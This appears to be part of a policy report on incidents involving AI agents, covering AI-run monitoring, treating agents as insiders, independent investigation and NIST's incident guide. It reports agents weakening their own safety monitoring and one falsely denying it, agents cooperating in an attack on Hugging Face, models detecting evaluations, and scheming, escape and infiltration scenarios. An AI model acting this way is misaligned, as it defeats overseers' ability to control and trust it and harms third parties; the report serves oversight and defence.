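### AI systems that monitor other AI systems

METR's president, Chris Painter, made the claim that leading developers rely almost entirely on AI to monitor their models. He was testifying at a Senate subcommittee hearing on attacks by AI agents. Johnson placed the testimony in October, but METR's copy, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), gives the date as 30 September.

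The amount of text helps explain the reliance on AI agents. According to Semafor, the outside investigators at OpenAI had about 1,300 transcripts of agent runs, many containing millions of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. If the transcripts averaged only one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 working years to finish the records of this one investigation. Axios reports that these investigators also had to rely heavily on AI agents to get through the material.

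On 20 October, four days after the practices appeared, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026). OpenAI said the behavior could be "benign" over-persistence, but it had no satisfying explanation.

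Companies have long tried to prevent employees from changing the systems that record their own actions, and developers can restrict agents in the same way. An agent that misreads an instruction does much less harm if it cannot alter its monitor.

The restriction is harder to maintain when agents do a lot of the developer's own technical work. Hobbhahn cites an Anthropic figure that Claude leads 26% of the company's internal AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. A company that gives agents this much work may also want them to repair or improve its monitoring software. It would then need a separate monitor that those agents can't change, and staff to check that it stays separate.

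The two cases also show a weakness in the October definition. If an agent takes an ordinary instruction as permission to weaken monitoring, the sensible view is that it acted uninstructed, because the operator never directed it to reduce oversight. But the agent was arguably following instructions as it understood them, and an operator that prefers not to report the incident could argue that its own wording caused the problem.

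Monitoring is least reliable when the evidence comes from the agent itself. After a break-in, investigators can check an employee's account against the logs. But OpenAI's case shows that an agent's account may be false, and the agent may also have changed the logs. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that models increasingly detect when someone is evaluating them. Testers then have to guess how a model would behave if it hadn't detected the test.

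Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing company Apollo Research, also told senators that the tools for detecting misaligned AI are getting worse. This supports Verma's argument, but mainly for monitors that try to infer an agent's intentions from what it writes. Checking whether a machine has contacted an unapproved address doesn't require knowing the agent's intentions, and developers can take that kind of monitoring from conventional security almost unchanged. A monitor that detects the misuse of permitted access is much harder to build, and the AISI and Medicare cases both required one.

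### Treating an agent as an insider

Security teams also have methods for dealing with insiders, the people who already have access. An insider may be a dishonest employee, a careless one, or someone whose account a criminal has taken over. Usual precautions include dividing sensitive jobs among several people, requiring a second person's approval for dangerous actions, and withdrawing access that someone no longer needs.

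In October, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, proposed that companies treat advanced models like any other powerful insider who might make a mistake or be compromised. An authorized person should always be able to stop a model mid-task, according to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (October 2026).

The insider-threat model fits control incidents better than one designed for outside attacks, because an operator usually gives its agent some access on purpose. It also avoids the argument over whether agents have motives, since careless insiders can do harm without meaning to. In AISI's exercise, requiring a person to approve anything an agent posts in public would probably have stopped the attempt to get malicious code into an open-source project. It would also have slowed the exercise and yielded less information about what the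 agents do when left alone.

Some of the methods won't transfer, though. Companies deter employees with the threat of dismissal or prosecution and check their backgrounds before hiring them, but neither measure does much with an agent. Requiring a second approval is also weak protection if the second approver is another copy of the same model. OpenAI's agents worked together against Hugging Face, so an operator can't assume that one agent will object to what another is doing. At least one approver should be a person or a fixed rule.

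Hobbhahn applies the insider comparison to a more alarming case that Apollo studies, scheming, in which a model knowingly deceives people to pursue its own goals. He describes a scheming model as a new kind of insider threat that seems to help its operator while working against them. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, separates such infiltration from break-ins and breakouts, and regards it as still hypothetical, though perhaps not far off. Nadella's proposal is useful even if such infiltration never happens, because the mistakes an agent can make with powerful access are reason enough to limit that access.

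### Investigating incidents as accidents

Accident investigation doesn't assume an attacker either. After a plane crash, investigators ask how the aircraft, its crew and the organizations around them together caused the accident, and how to prevent another. Incident responders ask some of the same questions, but they usually work for the organization that had the incident, and their first duty is to get its systems running safely again.

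METR wants independent investigators to investigate misbehavior by AI agents. According to The Decoder, they would try to find out whether particular rounds of reinforcement learning had encouraged the misbehavior, whether it had emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would deal with the root causes. They would need to run the models involved, try to reproduce the behavior in similar situations, read complete transcripts and interview staff. METR acknowledges that such an investigation could take weeks or months, so it suggests narrower ones to establish the basic facts sooner.

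The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack needed OpenAI's consent to work at the company. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams argue that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts of the attack and OpenAI's conduct. They accept that the breach was less serious than a plane crash, but want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony and bring in outside specialists such as METR. Toh (2026), in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, also wants the government to examine systemic failures beyond a single incident, with a view to regulation.

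An investigation of an AI incident may not find a single defect, such as the cracked bolt that an aviation investigation might find. Microsoft warns that the root cause of an AI failure is "a probability distribution" rather than a line of code, and that the same prompt may give a different result tomorrow. In separate guidance, Microsoft notes that an investigation may narrow down the contributing factors without isolating one defect. However, AI investigators have an advantage over crash investigators because a developer can run the same model a thousand times in a closed environment, change one condition at a time and see how often the behavior returns.

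Lawsuits may make companies less willing to cooperate with investigators, since a developer that expects every admission to end up in court has a good reason to say as little as possible. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California on 29 September over the Hugging Face attack. The group wants a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computers without permission. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". In aviation, US law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, so that its investigators can look for causes without deciding who pays.

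### NIST's plan to revise its guide

NIST already lists an update of SP 800-61, its standard incident response guide, among the main areas for future work, along with possible new resources to help model developers prepare for incidents. It also plans work on sharing information about incidents. By 2 November it had published the results of its May workshop as Internal Report 8621, which covers current practice, gaps in preparedness and the responsibilities of the organizations involved.

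NIST finished the current edition of the guide in April 2025, 13 years after the previous one. Its wish to update the guide again so soon suggests that AI incidents don't fit it well. Updating the guide also suggests that NIST, like the Japanese institute, expects to extend the existing approach rather than replace it. The workshop took place two months before the Hugging Face attack became public, so the case for a revision doesn't depend on the summer's break-ins, although they make it more urgent.

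The seven examples in the general guide all involve an attacker, and the guide could easily add one without an attacker. Detailed advice on training and testing agents probably belongs in new resources for developers, since most organizations that use the guide will never train a model. The October practices could serve as a first draft of those resources.

### Which methods carry over, and which causes remain

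Victims can respond to a break-in by an AI agent much as they would to any other. Operators can adopt least privilege, network segmentation, drills and protected records with little change.

Sandboxes, monitoring and recovery need substantial changes, because the agent starts inside the network, may misuse access it already has and will probably run again. The October practices include many of these changes, at least in outline.

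Conventional methods have been tested less in the other two situations Sourbut describes. If an agent fully escaped and was running on computers its developer didn't control, the developer could no longer simply stop the process. Responders would have to find the machines and get their owners or hosting companies to disconnect them, as they do with botnets. If an agent had secretly infiltrated the developer's own systems, recovery would depend on having some clean copies and trustworthy monitors left. Restricting access to model weights makes a full escape less likely, but wouldn't help much against a hidden agent already inside.

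Flawed training is the most important cause that security methods don't address. If a model has learned in training that getting the right answer earns a reward however it gets there, a stronger sandbox blocks some improper methods, but the model will still tend to look for others. The agencies include secure development practices for foundation models among the established preparations, but these mostly protect a model and its data from tampering, and a developer can teach a model bad habits without any tampering. The people who train the model have to find and change those habits, which is why METR wants investigators to examine the training as well as the break-in.

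Money is another cause, because the developer bears Hartman's trade-offs in capability and speed while others bear much of the damage from a break-in. Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the September hearing, suggested making developers liable when their systems cause damage, or "if you break it, you pay for it," according to Liu. Liability could give developers a stronger reason to pay for good controls than voluntary guidance does, though it might also make them more cautious about what they tell investigators.

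Test design can also contribute to incidents, as the unsolved tasks in OpenAI's test and AISI's misleading instructions probably did. Developers could check that tasks are solvable before using them, and let agents report that they are stuck without penalty. These steps would not have stopped every agent, but they take far less work than investigating a break-in.
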